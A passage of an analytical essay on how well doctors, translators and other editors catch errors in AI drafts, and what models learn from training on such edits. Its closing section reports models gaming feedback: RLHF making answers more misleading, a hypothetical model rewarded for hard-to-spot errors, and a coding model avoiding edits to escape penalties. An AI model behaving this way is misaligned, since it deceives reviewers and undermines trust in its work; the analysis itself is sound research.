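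Perceived assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived quality. This doesn't show whether assertive answers seem better or good answers seem more assertive, but the answers models wrote when told to be cautious got the lowest scores. Training a model on such scores may therefore make it more confident as well as better.

AI text is sometimes wrong because it states a claim more confidently than its source did. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies how language models change the certainty of scientific claims when they rewrite them. The same could happen in a clinic if Mrs. K. said that penicillin might have caused her hives and the note recorded a definite allergy. The sentence would look normal, so to catch the error her doctor would need to remember the "might" or go back to the recording.

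Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers rated answers but didn't correct them. An editor working through a text line by line might notice more errors than a rater. But the crowdworkers had a list of errors to look for, which most editors don't, so it is hard to say which group would miss more.

### Length, citations and approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined the effects of training a model on human approval. People judging the model's answers to questions were wrong 58.5% of the time after this training, up from 42.9% before it. For programs, their error rate rose to 45.7% from 31.3%. People approved of more of the model's work, though it wasn't necessarily more correct, and they accepted more wrong answers as right. The result shows that AI text can become more misleading, but not which feature is responsible, because the training could have changed the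 arguments and layout as well as the tone.

Length and citations may be two of those features. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics evaluated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat over three rounds. They tended to favor long, formally structured answers with many references, often without consistently checking the quality of the references. Answer length varied widely between systems. When asked about passengers' rights on delayed buses, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386.

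In the last round, the researchers asked about things that didn't exist. Gemini described the outcomes of an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels that never took place and cited reputable sources on related subjects. When asked about an invented UNESCO charter, it correctly said there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators objected to that answer.

The study's three evaluators belonged to the research team. With so few evaluators and no count of the errors present, the study can't give a catch rate. It does suggest a problem for the evidence view, because a citation that lets readers check a claim can also make them feel they don't need to.

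### Editing a good machine translation

Translation is a better test of correction, because editors change the text and normally have the original beside it. *Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues at Google, 2024) compared 11 ways of producing translations, some of which had professional editors revise machine output. The best English-German machine translation in the study came from GPT-4 and covered 460 segments, each about a paragraph long.

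Other experts then marked the remaining errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics, which gives each error a penalty based on its severity. In the version described by Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, a minor error gets 1 point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. A neutral error, where a better wording exists but the translation isn't really wrong, gets none. A segment with 5 points or more therefore has at least five minor errors or one major or critical error.

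| Penalty for the segment | Before human editing | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (free of errors) | 33.5% | 45.7% |
| Above 0 but below 5 | 40.0% | 31.0% |
| 5 or more (seriously flawed) | 26.5% | 23.3% |

Editing raised the share of error-free segments by 12.2 percentage points but cut the share of seriously flawed ones by only 3.2 points. This looks like strong support for the view that editors catch only surface errors, since they seem to have fixed the nearly perfect segments and left the bad ones alone.

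However, these are net figures, so they don't give catch rates. An editor can fix one major error in a segment and leave another, so that the segment stays in the bottom row. Editors can also introduce errors, and Liu and colleagues found that editing made some segments worse. The number of major errors in the whole translation fell from 211 to 202, which could mean that the editors corrected 9 (4%) and introduced none, or that they corrected 60 (28%) and introduced 51. Liu and colleagues reported totals because it was hard to determine automatically whether an editor had corrected a particular error.

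Minder and colleagues tracked each error individually, though in only 24 machine translations of research abstracts from English into French. Two people edited each translation, giving them 711 chances to correct an error. They corrected the error in 449 cases (63%), made a poor correction in 63 and left it alone in 199. They also introduced 59 errors into passages that had been correct. A before-and-after count would show errors falling by 55%, not far below the 63% that the editors corrected. Most of the errors concerned language or terminology, so the 63% figure doesn't measure how often editors catch deep errors.

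### Why editors change machine text more

Another of Liu and colleagues' results seems to show that editors are warier of machine text than of human text. Editors changed 68.2% of segments in the best English-German machine translation but only 35.4% of those by a professional translator, even though the machine translation was better, averaging 3.30 penalty points per segment against the translator's 3.79. The researchers suggest that editors overlook errors in human translations because the patterns are familiar, while the less familiar patterns of machine text make errors easier to notice.

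For English-German, there is a simpler explanation. The machine made fewer major errors than the translator but more minor ones (891 against 745), including nearly twice as many minor fluency errors. Editors who fix whatever reads badly would therefore change more of the machine's text.

This explanation fails for Chinese-English. Editors changed 70.6% of the machine's segments and 47.5% of the translator's, although the machine made fewer major, minor and fluency errors. The experts found nothing wrong with 490 of the machine's 1,175 segments. Editors changed 830, so at least 145 of those had no marked error. Editors seem to have made extra changes because of something about machine text or because of what they expected of it.

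The extra changes did little to reduce serious errors. In English-German, editors changed almost twice as many segments in the machine's text as in the translator's, but the number of major errors fell by nine in the machine's text and by seven in the translator's. An AI editor reduced the translator's major errors by 73, so the human editors had left many to find. Unfamiliar phrasing may well make editors look more closely, but mostly, it seems, at a sentence's wording.

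Editors' beliefs about a text might also matter. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021), 15 professionals edited translations from English into Czech, knowing only that each could be human or automatic. They changed the human translations less. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, the edited human text scored 0.90 and the edited machine text averaged 0.75. That could simply mean that the human translations needed less work.

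The clearer evidence comes from one machine translation system whose raw output went to two groups. Post-editors in the first round changed it a good deal, and their versions had a similarity of 0.80 to the raw output. Reviewers in the second round expected text closer to its final form and were told to fix only true errors. They changed less, with a similarity of 0.92. But they also recorded more severe errors in this text than in the average translation they saw, so they may have noticed serious faults that took few words to fix.

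Evidence is mixed on whether a text's origin alone affects how people correct it. Li and Daems (2025), in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality*, describe an earlier experiment by Daems and Macken that misled professionals about whether a person or a machine had written the text they were editing. The professionals made the most changes to machine text when they thought a person had written it, and those edits improved the text most. This is the opposite of what we would expect if suspicion of machines made people more careful.

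Li and Daems gave 16 student translators human and machine English translations of two short Chinese texts, without saying which was which. They matched the translations so that each contained eight errors with the same total severity. The quality of the students' revisions depended on the type of text and on where they thought the translation came from, but the study is too small to show much about editors in general. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged arguments labeled as coming from different sources, and the labels also influenced their judgments. They were about equally confident whether or not an argument contained a fallacy, so an editor's certainty may not be a good guide to whether a text contains errors.

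### Better drafts leave harder errors

A fluent draft can have a low catch rate without hiding anything. Better systems make fewer mistakes, and the mistakes they stop making may be the easy ones to spot. Yamada, in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, shows how hard it is to separate the two effects. In 2014, 43 students edited a translation of an English text about Steve Jobs into Japanese by Google's older statistical system. After Google introduced a more fluent neural system, 28 similar students edited its translation of the same text:

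| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Average number corrected | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Share corrected | 77.7% | 68% |
| Average number left | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the more fluent draft. Yamada suggests that the newer system's errors are harder to edit because they are more like a person's.

But suppose students correct 90% of easy errors and 55% of hard ones in any draft. If the older translation had 20 easy errors and 11 hard ones, they would correct about 24 of the 31, or 78%. If the newer one had 4 easy errors and 6 hard ones, they would correct about 7 of the 10, or 69%. These invented numbers closely reproduce the result, even though students correct the same share of each kind of error in both translations. Testing code before review has a similar effect.

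If polish hides errors, a developer could help editors by making drafts plainer or less confident, but this would not help if the remaining errors are simply harder. Either way, the students ended up with fewer than half as many major errors when they started from the better draft.

Liu and colleagues' results have the same ambiguity. When editors revised a mediocre machine translation, major errors fell by 41%, from 470 to 276, compared with a 4% drop for the best translation. The mediocre translation read worse, but the errors themselves may also have been more obvious. After both were edited, the mediocre translation still scored worse than the best one.

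Minder and colleagues found an exception to the rule that better drafts lead to better final texts. DeepL produced the best raw translations, but after editing, Systran's scored higher, at 89.7 out of 100 against DeepL's 84.5. About 90% of Systran's errors concerned language and terminology, compared with about three-quarters of DeepL's, so editors may have found Systran's errors easier to fix. With so few translations, the difference could also be due to chance.

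Hosking and colleagues' experiment also has this problem, because the models wrote a new answer for each tone, and the assertive answers may have contained subtler false statements. That seems unlikely to explain everything, since crowdworkers also overlooked more repetition, and there is no obvious reason for repetition to become subtler when a model sounds confident. The evidence therefore suggests that a confident tone makes people less likely to object to factual errors. Unfamiliar phrasing better explains the extra edits to machine text, most of which concern form. The difficulty of major translation errors could explain their low correction rates even if fluency had no effect.

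### Keeping the errors the same

An experiment could test this by putting the same deep errors into drafts that differ only in wording. Researchers could write one version of Mrs. K.'s note in smooth prose and another in awkward prose, both with the same wrong dose and missing allergy. They would randomly assign editors to versions, then record whether each editor corrected each error, corrected it badly or left it alone.

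The researchers would have to vary confidence separately from fluency. If the only hedged statement in the note were "the dose may be 40 mg", the doctor would know where to look, so the cautious version should hedge true and false statements equally. To test whether it matters who editors think wrote the draft, the researchers could also tell some editors that a colleague wrote it and others that an AI system did.

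*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) already used parts of this design. It planted 13 critical errors in machine translations, for example by negating a statement or altering a number. The study involved 42 professional translators, and the editing software recorded the main group's keystrokes. The study tested whether highlighting suspect words helps, so it didn't vary how polished the text was, but the same method would work for testing that.

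With ten planted errors per editor, the experiment would need at least 35 editors for each version, and more if some editors are much better at finding errors than others. By a standard calculation, reliably telling a 40% catch rate from a 30% one takes about 350 chances to catch an error in each version.

If polish hides deep errors, editors will catch fewer of them in the smooth version. If better drafts have lower catch rates only because their errors are harder to catch, the rates will be the same for both versions, since both contain the same errors. If awkward phrasing draws attention only to form, editors will make more changes to the awkward version but won't correct more doses.

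Half of the editors should also have the prescription and a transcript of the visit. If the evidence view is right, polish should make little difference to these editors. If they still miss more errors in the smooth version, they will be doing the same as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who had the article in front of them.

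## Whether subject knowledge and responsibility lead to deeper corrections

The BMJ's reviewers knew their subject but found only about three in ten of the major errors that researchers had planted in medical papers. Doctors who correct an AI scribe's notes were also at the visit and have to sign the result, so if expertise leads anyone to make deeper corrections, it should lead them to. They change clinical content much more often than wording and catch some serious errors that other people have missed, but they also sign notes that still contain serious errors.

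### What doctors change in AI notes

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with the notes that clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, made from them. The sample covered 200 clinical encounters, 73 clinicians and 33 specialties. The researchers grouped the changes into 713 "edit units", each made up of the sentences that a change touched, and labeled every unit by what the clinician had altered:

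| What the edit concerned | Share of the 713 edit units |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders for them | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Terminology | 11.6% |
| Names and other personal details | 8.8% |
| Language style | 7.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one unit can have several labels.

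Some of these edits were clearly deep corrections. One clinician changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit. Another changed a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease, to a suspected drug reaction after a test came back negative. A proofreader who had no medical training and saw only the draft couldn't have made either change.

But the percentages are shares of the edits, so they don't measure what fraction of the errors clinicians caught. Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, and they didn't check the drafts or the final versions against a recording. Some of the edits may have been mistakes, which matters to anyone who trains a model on them.

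The labels make changes in form look rarer than they were. "Style" covered only politeness and degree of certainty, while "terminology" covered only abbreviations and swaps between medical and everyday words. No label covered spelling, grammar or shortening a sentence, although clinicians often condensed and reorganized the drafts. Some style edits were also deep, such as changing "due to" to "likely due to", which alters a medical claim. Some edits to content changed no facts, such as replacing the brand name Lexapro with the generic name escitalopram.

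Even so, doctors who only tidied the prose would hardly have made 195 edits involving medication. The surface view is wrong that these correctors mostly ignore content, though they could still be missing most of the errors in it.

### Why doctors make these changes

The same team then interviewed 30 clinicians at the same university about why they edit AI-drafted notes (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*). Most were frequent users of one AI scribe. Twenty-six talked about making notes more professional or quicker to read, 25 about adding the detail their specialty needs, and 25 about billing, legal risk or matching a claim to the evidence. Only 17 talked about correcting mistakes to keep the record accurate. The interviewers had prompted them with examples, and the counts don't show how often clinicians make each kind of edit,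 but they suggest that accuracy is only one of several things clinicians consider while editing.

Many of the mistakes they described would be hard to find for someone who wasn't at the visit. One draft said that a patient had received a transplant, when the patient's spouse had. Another included a discussion of someone else's chemotherapy, because a nurse had come into the room to ask about it. Both errors could look normal in a note. The doctor caught them by remembering the visit, which is how the evidence view would explain it.

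In other cases, medical knowledge was enough. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who wrote to her doctor about constant nausea. The AI's draft reply suggested that she might need to change her diet because of the drug. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant. A doctor knows to ask this, though no document would have shown that the question was missing. Similarly, the cardiologists in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* caught a draft that advised a patient to continue chemotherapy, advice a cardiologist would not normally give.

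Responsibility affects what doctors look for, but it doesn't always lead them to errors. One specialist in the interviews writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", partly as legal protection in case the diagnosis changes. A neurosurgeon makes sure that notes record how many weeks of physical therapy a patient has tried, because insurers want to know this before approving an operation. Both edits may improve the note, and the second repairs an omission. But a doctor who edits with insurers and lawyers in mind will give most attention to the details they might question, and they are unlikely to question a plausible dose until it harms someone.

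Doctors with similar responsibilities also edit very differently. In the Davis pilot, Taylor and colleagues found that the average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Part of that range must reflect taste and specialty, but it's hard to believe that physicians at both ends checked equally carefully.

### What is left in signed notes

Finding out what doctors miss requires comparing the signed note with what was said. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), credits human review with cutting clinically significant errors "from 63.6% to 7.8%". These figures are the shares of notes with at least one such error, and they come from an older study of dictation by Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. Most of the drop happened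 before the doctors saw the text.

Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that doctors at two American health systems dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of every recording to count the errors at each stage. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care, a bill or a lawsuit.

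| | Software's draft | After the transcriptionist | After the doctor signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 (63.6%) | 32 (14.7%) | 17 (7.8%) |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| All other errors | 7,693 | 420 | 307 |
| Errors about medication | 186 | 15 | 6 |
| Errors about the physical examination | 45 | 15 | 15 |

(The last two rows include both clinically significant errors and others.)

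The transcriptionists cut the number of clinically significant errors by 91%. They hadn't met the patients and didn't sign the notes, but they had the recordings. This result fits the evidence view well, although many of the software's errors were absurd enough to spot without a recording. The software turned "serial" into "cereal", for instance, and "follow up in 3 to 5 days" into "neck veins are evaluated".

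The doctors could correct only the errors that the transcriptionists had left. They cut the clinically significant ones by about half, from 41 to 21, but the others by only 27%, as the expertise view predicts for people who know which errors matter. They also seem to have paid particular attention to drugs, since medication errors fell from 15 to 6 while errors about the physical examination didn't fall. These numbers are small, though, and they are net figures.

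Doctors had plainly signed other notes without reading them carefully. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a row of question marks so the doctor can fill it in. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Anyone who read the line would have seen the marks. The doctors were responsible for these notes and knew or could look up the missing words, but neither their responsibility nor their knowledge helped if they signed without reading.

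Doctors may also have forgotten details of the visits by the time they signed the notes. They signed half of the notes about a day or more after getting them back, and one after 146 days.

The 7.8% figure is a poor guide to AI scribes. Doctors had dictated these notes, so the software only had to get their words right, whereas a scribe also selects and summarizes the content. Its errors are more likely to read well. Usually no transcriptionist reviews the draft either, so the doctor may be the only person who checks it. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, on AI-drafted letters to cancer patients, warns that this way of working assumes experts will catch every critical error, when people tend to trust automated output too much.

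Zhou and colleagues' counts are probably too low as well. Two researchers separately marked the errors in 33 of the texts, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, even though they had the correct text to compare with and finding errors was their whole task. Most of the errors that only one of them found were minor, but this is further evidence that people overlook errors even when they can check a reliable source.

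### One invented procedure

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they did the same cases again by editing drafts that an AI system had written from medical records. One draft included a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed the error, and the least experienced one left it in.

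This seems to support the expertise view, but it is only one error. Five successes out of six are compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to over 99%, and one physician's lapse is weak evidence about experience in general. The physicians had also written up the same patient shortly before, so they remembered the facts better than most editors would. On the other hand, they spent a median of only 32 seconds on each AI-assisted note, and five of the six noticed the splint even though no patient's care depended on the result.

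The rest of their editing did less for accuracy. Three other physicians rated the notes without knowing how each had been written. On a five-point scale, editing raised the drafts' average score for conciseness from 3.98 to 4.23 but lowered completeness from 4.34 to 4.23 and correctness from 4.45 to 4.38. The losses are tiny, and the raters often disagreed about correctness, but the losses suggest that experts sometimes cut something a reader would have wanted when they shorten a sound draft.

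### Missing information

Six of the 50 drafts in Seoul left something out. Song and colleagues checked the physicians' handwritten notes for the same items and found that 21 of those 36 notes (58%) left them out too. They concluded that the items were probably unimportant. Another possibility is that doctors and AI systems tend to leave out the same things, in which case a doctor is poorly suited to fix the draft's omissions. The researchers checked the edited notes for the invented splint but not for the missing items, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

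O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions are particularly hard to catch because there is nothing on the page to correct. Medical knowledge helps when the missing item belongs in every note. Any doctor knows that a note should cover allergies, and one clinician in the Irvine interviews said that most of their edits to a patient's history were to record symptoms the patient had denied having. Such knowledge is less help when the draft omits a remark that nobody could have predicted. In the Davis pilot, one draft left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, an omission the physician rated 4 out of 5 for potential harm.

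Omissions also seem to be more common than inventions, though each one is less likely to matter. In the review by O'Kane and colleagues, omissions amounted to 3.45% of the sentences in a transcript, and inventions to 1.47% of the sentences in a note. Reviewers classed 44% of the inventions as capable of major harm, but only 16.7% of the omissions. A transcript is usually much longer than a note, so the difference in number is larger than the two rates suggest. If each visit produced a transcript of 200 sentences and a note of 30, there would be about seven omissions per visit, one of them major. There would be less than one invented sentence for every two visits, and a major one about every five visits.

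Doctors do notice omissions when they have a reason to look. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians in San Diego commented on 147 AI summaries of patients' records. Reviewers of the comments counted 46 complaints about missing information and five about invented or wrong information. One physician pointed out that a summary omitted the patient's ongoing assessment for a kidney transplant, which appeared in one of the summarized notes. Kahl and colleagues say that missing information is harder to detect than invented information, but their figures don't show whether this is true, because nobody counted the omissions the physicians overlooked. The tool also used a 2023 model that could read only a few notes at a time, so it probably left out more than a current one would.

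Physicians in the Davis study also had to look for omissions, because the survey asked whether the draft lacked anything they would have included. They typically answered within about four hours of the visit. A doctor hurrying through a stack of notes two days later, without that question to answer, would probably notice fewer omissions.

Only Zhou and colleagues' data allow a direct comparison between missing words and other errors. During the doctors' review, missing words or phrases fell by 24%, from 174 to 133, and added ones fell by 18%, from 99 to 81. Substitutions that made complete nonsense fell by 61%, from 31 to 12. So doctors were no worse at fixing missing words than added ones, but much better at fixing nonsense. In one case, a doctor had dictated that a patient should take oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", but the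 sentence still read normally, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor noticed the omission.

Most of the missing words mattered much less than that, and a missing word is easier to find than a missing topic. In the study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians also caught planted omissions about as often as planted objective errors. Omissions may still be especially hard for experts to catch, but the evidence is weaker than the reviews suggest.

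Expertise doesn't help if the information never reached the doctor. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated visits in which an interpreter made mistakes while two AI scribes took notes. Of the interpreter's nine omissions, six carried over into one scribe's notes and seven into the other's. Mistakes in interpreting the patient's words got through far more often (8 and 10 times out of 10) than mistakes in interpreting the clinician's words (3 and 2 out of 10), presumably because the scribes also recorded what the clinician originally said. If Mrs. K. had described her hives through an interpreter who left them out, her doctor could read the note carefully, sign it and still not know about the allergy.

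### Researchers and translators on the same abstracts

Doctors' expertise is hard to separate from their presence at the visit. Minder and colleagues came closer to isolating it by having two groups edit the same 24 machine-translated abstracts. One group drew on 16 researchers in natural language processing, the field that the abstracts were about. The other drew on four people with a background in translation or linguistics. The researchers left far fewer errors alone:

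| | Researchers | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty passages | 353 | 358 |
| Corrected | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Changed, but still faulty | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Left untouched | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
| Errors introduced into correct passages | 33 | 26 |

If subject knowledge explains this, the researchers' advantage should be greatest where the text depends on the subject. Minder and colleagues sorted errors by type only in the finished texts, which mix untouched errors with badly corrected and new ones. The researchers' versions averaged 1.6 terminology errors each and the translators' averaged 2.6, compared with between 4.5 and 8.1 in the raw translations, depending on the system. Over 24 texts, that is roughly 38 terminology errors for the researchers and 61 for the translators. Their finished texts had 131 and 190 errors altogether, so terminology accounts for only about 23 of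 the translators' 59 extra errors.

Some of the others also depended on knowing the field. The translators' most common remaining error was mistranslating complex noun phrases, which ranked only eighth among the researchers' remaining errors. To put a phrase like "machine translation error annotation" into French, an editor has to work out which noun depends on which, which will be easy for someone who annotates errors for a living.

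Effort may also explain part of the gap. Across all the abstracts in the project, the researchers changed about twice as much text as the translators did. Under professional guidelines, post-editors should make only necessary changes, so the translators may have noticed some faults and left them uncorrected, as several of Harwood's proofreaders did.

The researchers did worse on omissions, which were the third most common error in their versions but weren't among the ten most common in the translators' versions or in any system's raw output. The researchers therefore probably introduced many of them, perhaps on purpose, by trimming sentences they thought unnecessary. Minder and colleagues also conclude that the translators stayed closer to the original meaning, because errors of meaning made up a smaller share of the errors they left. But the translators left more errors overall. If errors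 of meaning were 36% of the researchers' 131 errors and 25% of the translators' 190, each group would have left about 47 of them.

The biggest difficulty is that Minder and colleagues encouraged the researchers to edit their own papers. Authors know what their abstracts are supposed to say, so they have evidence that even a translator who knows the field lacks. Authors also have more reason to care about the result. The comparison therefore mixes knowledge, access to the facts and responsibility, as a doctor's review of a note does. There were also only four translators, so one careless person could make a large difference. All the critical errors in the edited texts came from one translator's version of one abstract.

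### Separating knowledge, access and responsibility

That experiment would be much more informative if each researcher edited one of their own abstracts and one by a colleague on a similar subject. Comparing how well researchers and translators corrected the colleagues' abstracts would show how much knowing the field helps. Any further improvement on the researchers' own abstracts would come from knowing what they meant or from caring more about the paper.

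Clinical notes allow a fuller test because researchers can vary all three factors. They could plant four kinds of error in draft notes of recorded visits: misspellings, impossible doses such as 400 mg of lisinopril, plausible wrong doses such as 40 mg, and missing allergies. Half of the correctors would be doctors who hadn't been at the visit, and half would be transcriptionists. Half of each group would get the prescription and a transcript. Half would also be told that their name would appear on the note and that an auditor would trace any remaining error to them, while the others would expect somebody else to check their work.

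The different errors would show what each factor contributes. If catching errors depends mainly on knowledge, doctors should catch more of the 400 mg doses than transcriptionists do, with or without the documents, but be no better at catching the 40 mg doses. If it depends mainly on access, transcriptionists with the prescription should catch more of the 40 mg doses than doctors without it. Doctors with the transcript should catch the most missing allergies, because a corrector needs knowledge to think of the question and access to find the answer. If responsibility matters in its own right, people who expect an audit should catch more errors than people with the same knowledge and documents who don't expect one.

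Distinguishing a 40% catch rate from a 30% one would again take about 350 chances to catch an error in each group. The same 700 chances would be enough to test each of the three factors, because each factor divides all the participants in half. Testing whether two factors reinforce each other, for instance whether documents help mainly those who expect an audit, would take about four times as many chances for an effect of the same size.

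Researchers could add a group of doctors who had treated the patients, and have some edit on the same day and others a week later. If these doctors caught most of the 40 mg doses on the first day but few after a week, while still catching the 400 mg doses, their advantage would come from memory rather than medical knowledge or a sense of duty.

The researchers would also need to count changes to passages that were already correct. A person who expects an audit may catch more wrong doses, but may also add "likely" to diagnoses that the doctor had confirmed.

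## What a model learns from edits that leave errors in place

Suppose Mrs. K.'s doctor corrects "presure", tidies the clumsy sentence and signs the note. The note still lists 40 mg of lisinopril and doesn't mention penicillin. A developer who collects the draft and the signed note can train a model on them in three ways. The model can learn to imitate the signed note, to prefer it to the draft, or to write drafts that people change less. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* compares these three methods.

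The effect of a missed error depends on the method. Suppose 100 drafts contain a wrong dose and doctors catch 30 of them:

| Training method | The 30 drafts where the doctor corrected the dose | The 70 drafts where the doctor missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the signed note | Teaches the right dose | Teaches the wrong dose as right |
| Preferring the signed note to the draft | Teaches that the right dose is better | Teaches almost nothing about the dose |
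| Penalizing edits | Penalizes the wrong dose | Treats the wrong dose like a correct one |

### Imitating the signed note

Developers call the imitation method supervised fine-tuning. If x is the visit transcript and y′ is the signed note, training adjusts the model to increase log π(y′ | x), where π(y′ | x) is the probability that the model would write exactly that note. A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, so the log probability is a sum with one term for each piece of text. One term is for "40" after "Continue lisinopril", and training makes that number more likely in similar visits. The allergy has no term because the note doesn't mention it, but the model still trains on an example in which the patient described hives and the approved note left them out.

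*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) points out that ordinary fine-tuning also gives a serious error no more weight than a trivial one. The paper's alternative compares the draft with the edited version word by word. It makes the words the editor removed less likely and the words the editor added or kept more likely. If a doctor changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", training penalizes "takes", "one" and "daily" and rewards "patient" and "aspirin".

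Yao and colleagues call the words that editing leaves unchanged "verified sequences". In Mrs. K.'s note these would include "lisinopril 40 mg once daily", which nobody had verified. The method weights unchanged words separately, so a developer who doubts that doctors check everything could lower that weight. Yao and colleagues also scored their models partly on how closely the output matched edited notes, so a model that reproduced a missed error would get credit for it.

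Fine-tuning on imperfect corrections can still improve a model. Suppose a model gets the dose wrong at random in 10% of its notes, and doctors correct 30% of those errors before signing. The signed notes will have the wrong dose 7% of the time, and so will a model that imitates them perfectly. Training on more notes of the same kind won't push the rate below 7%. But if doctors then correct 30% of the errors in the improved model's drafts, training on those notes would bring the rate down to 4.9%.

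Errors that follow a pattern are harder to train out. Suppose the model always writes the old dose when the doctor has just changed the prescription. If doctors catch 30% of these errors, 70% of the signed notes for such visits will still have the old dose. A model trained on these notes that always chooses the most likely next word, as the models in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* did, could keep making the mistake every time. Doctors would have to catch more than half of these errors for the right dose to become more common than the old one in the training data.

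### Preferring the signed note to the draft

A developer can instead treat the signed note as the winner of a comparison with the draft. A common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the model to increase

log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] )

Here y is the draft, π₀ is the model before training, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training therefore makes the signed note more likely relative to the draft.

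"Presure" appears only in the draft, so training pushes its probability down. "40" appears in both versions, so its term comes up once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The two terms don't cancel exactly, because the doctor's other changes slightly alter the words before "40", but what remains has little to do with whether the dose is right. Neither version mentions the allergy, so its omission has no effect.

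This is an advantage over imitation. The 70 missed doses add little except noise, while the 30 corrected ones all move the model toward the right dose. With enough notes, a model could learn to get doses right from doctors who usually overlook dosing errors, as long as they sometimes notice them.

The same cancellation causes trouble when a correction is very small. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024), a study of feedback for clinical summaries, observes that DPO may work poorly in this case because it rewards and penalizes many of the same words. The study tries Yao and colleagues' method as a remedy, but that method rewards the words that the two versions share, including any wrong words left uncorrected.

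### Penalizing edits

The third method gives the model a penalty that grows with the amount people change. Suppose correctors catch 90% of surface errors and 30% of deep ones, and each correction costs one unit. A draft with S surface errors and D deep errors then has an expected penalty of 0.9 × S + 0.3 × D. Here are three models, the last of which makes deep errors that are harder to spot:

| | Surface errors per draft | Deep errors per draft | Deep errors caught | Expected penalty | Errors left after editing |
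|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 10 | 30% | 0.9 + 3.0 = 3.9 | 7.1 |
| Model B | 10 | 1 | 30% | 9.0 + 0.3 = 9.3 | 1.7 |
| Model C | 1 | 12 | 20% | 0.9 + 2.4 = 3.3 | 9.7 |

Model C gets the best score even though its text has the most errors, both before and after editing. Model B has the fewest errors in the finished text and gets by far the worst score.

But deep errors often take more work to fix. If correcting one counts for ten units, each deep error adds an expected 3.0 to the penalty, while each surface error still adds 0.9. Model B now has the lowest penalty at 12.0, compared with 30.9 for Model A and 24.9 for Model C. With these catch rates, a deep error adds more to the expected penalty than a surface error whenever its correction counts for more than three units.

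But Model C still beats Model A however large the penalty for each deep correction, because correctors find an average of 2.4 deep errors in Model C's drafts and 3.0 in Model A's. Increasing the penalty helps when a model makes too many deep errors and the difficulty of noticing them is fixed, but it also increases the reward for making them harder to notice.

Whether deep corrections take more editing depends on the error and the measure. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* counts the words or symbols that someone inserts, deletes or replaces. Changing 40 mg to 10 mg counts as one edit. Adding "She is allergic to penicillin, which gives her hives" counts as at least nine, and rewriting a program that does the wrong job could take thousands. The claim that deep corrections take more editing therefore holds better for omissions and misunderstandings than for wrong numbers.

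The amount of editing is only a rough guide even to the quality of prose. The professional writers whom Chakrabarty and colleagues hired to edit AI-written paragraphs also scored each draft from 1 to 10. The scores had a correlation of −0.31 with the amount of editing, which therefore accounted for only about a tenth of their variation. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made an average of 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. If a model were penalized for each edit, its penalty could fall by a third because a different person did the editing.

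A model can become like Model C without anyone intending it. If training favors text that draws fewer edits, it will favor errors that people overlook along with correct text. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found something similar with ratings, where training for human approval made a model better at convincing people but not better at the tasks.

Cursor's coding model exploited a gap in this kind of signal. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains the model on users' responses, with a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward came from the code changes the model made. At one point the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It edited code in a shrinking share of responses until the engineers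 noticed and changed the reward.

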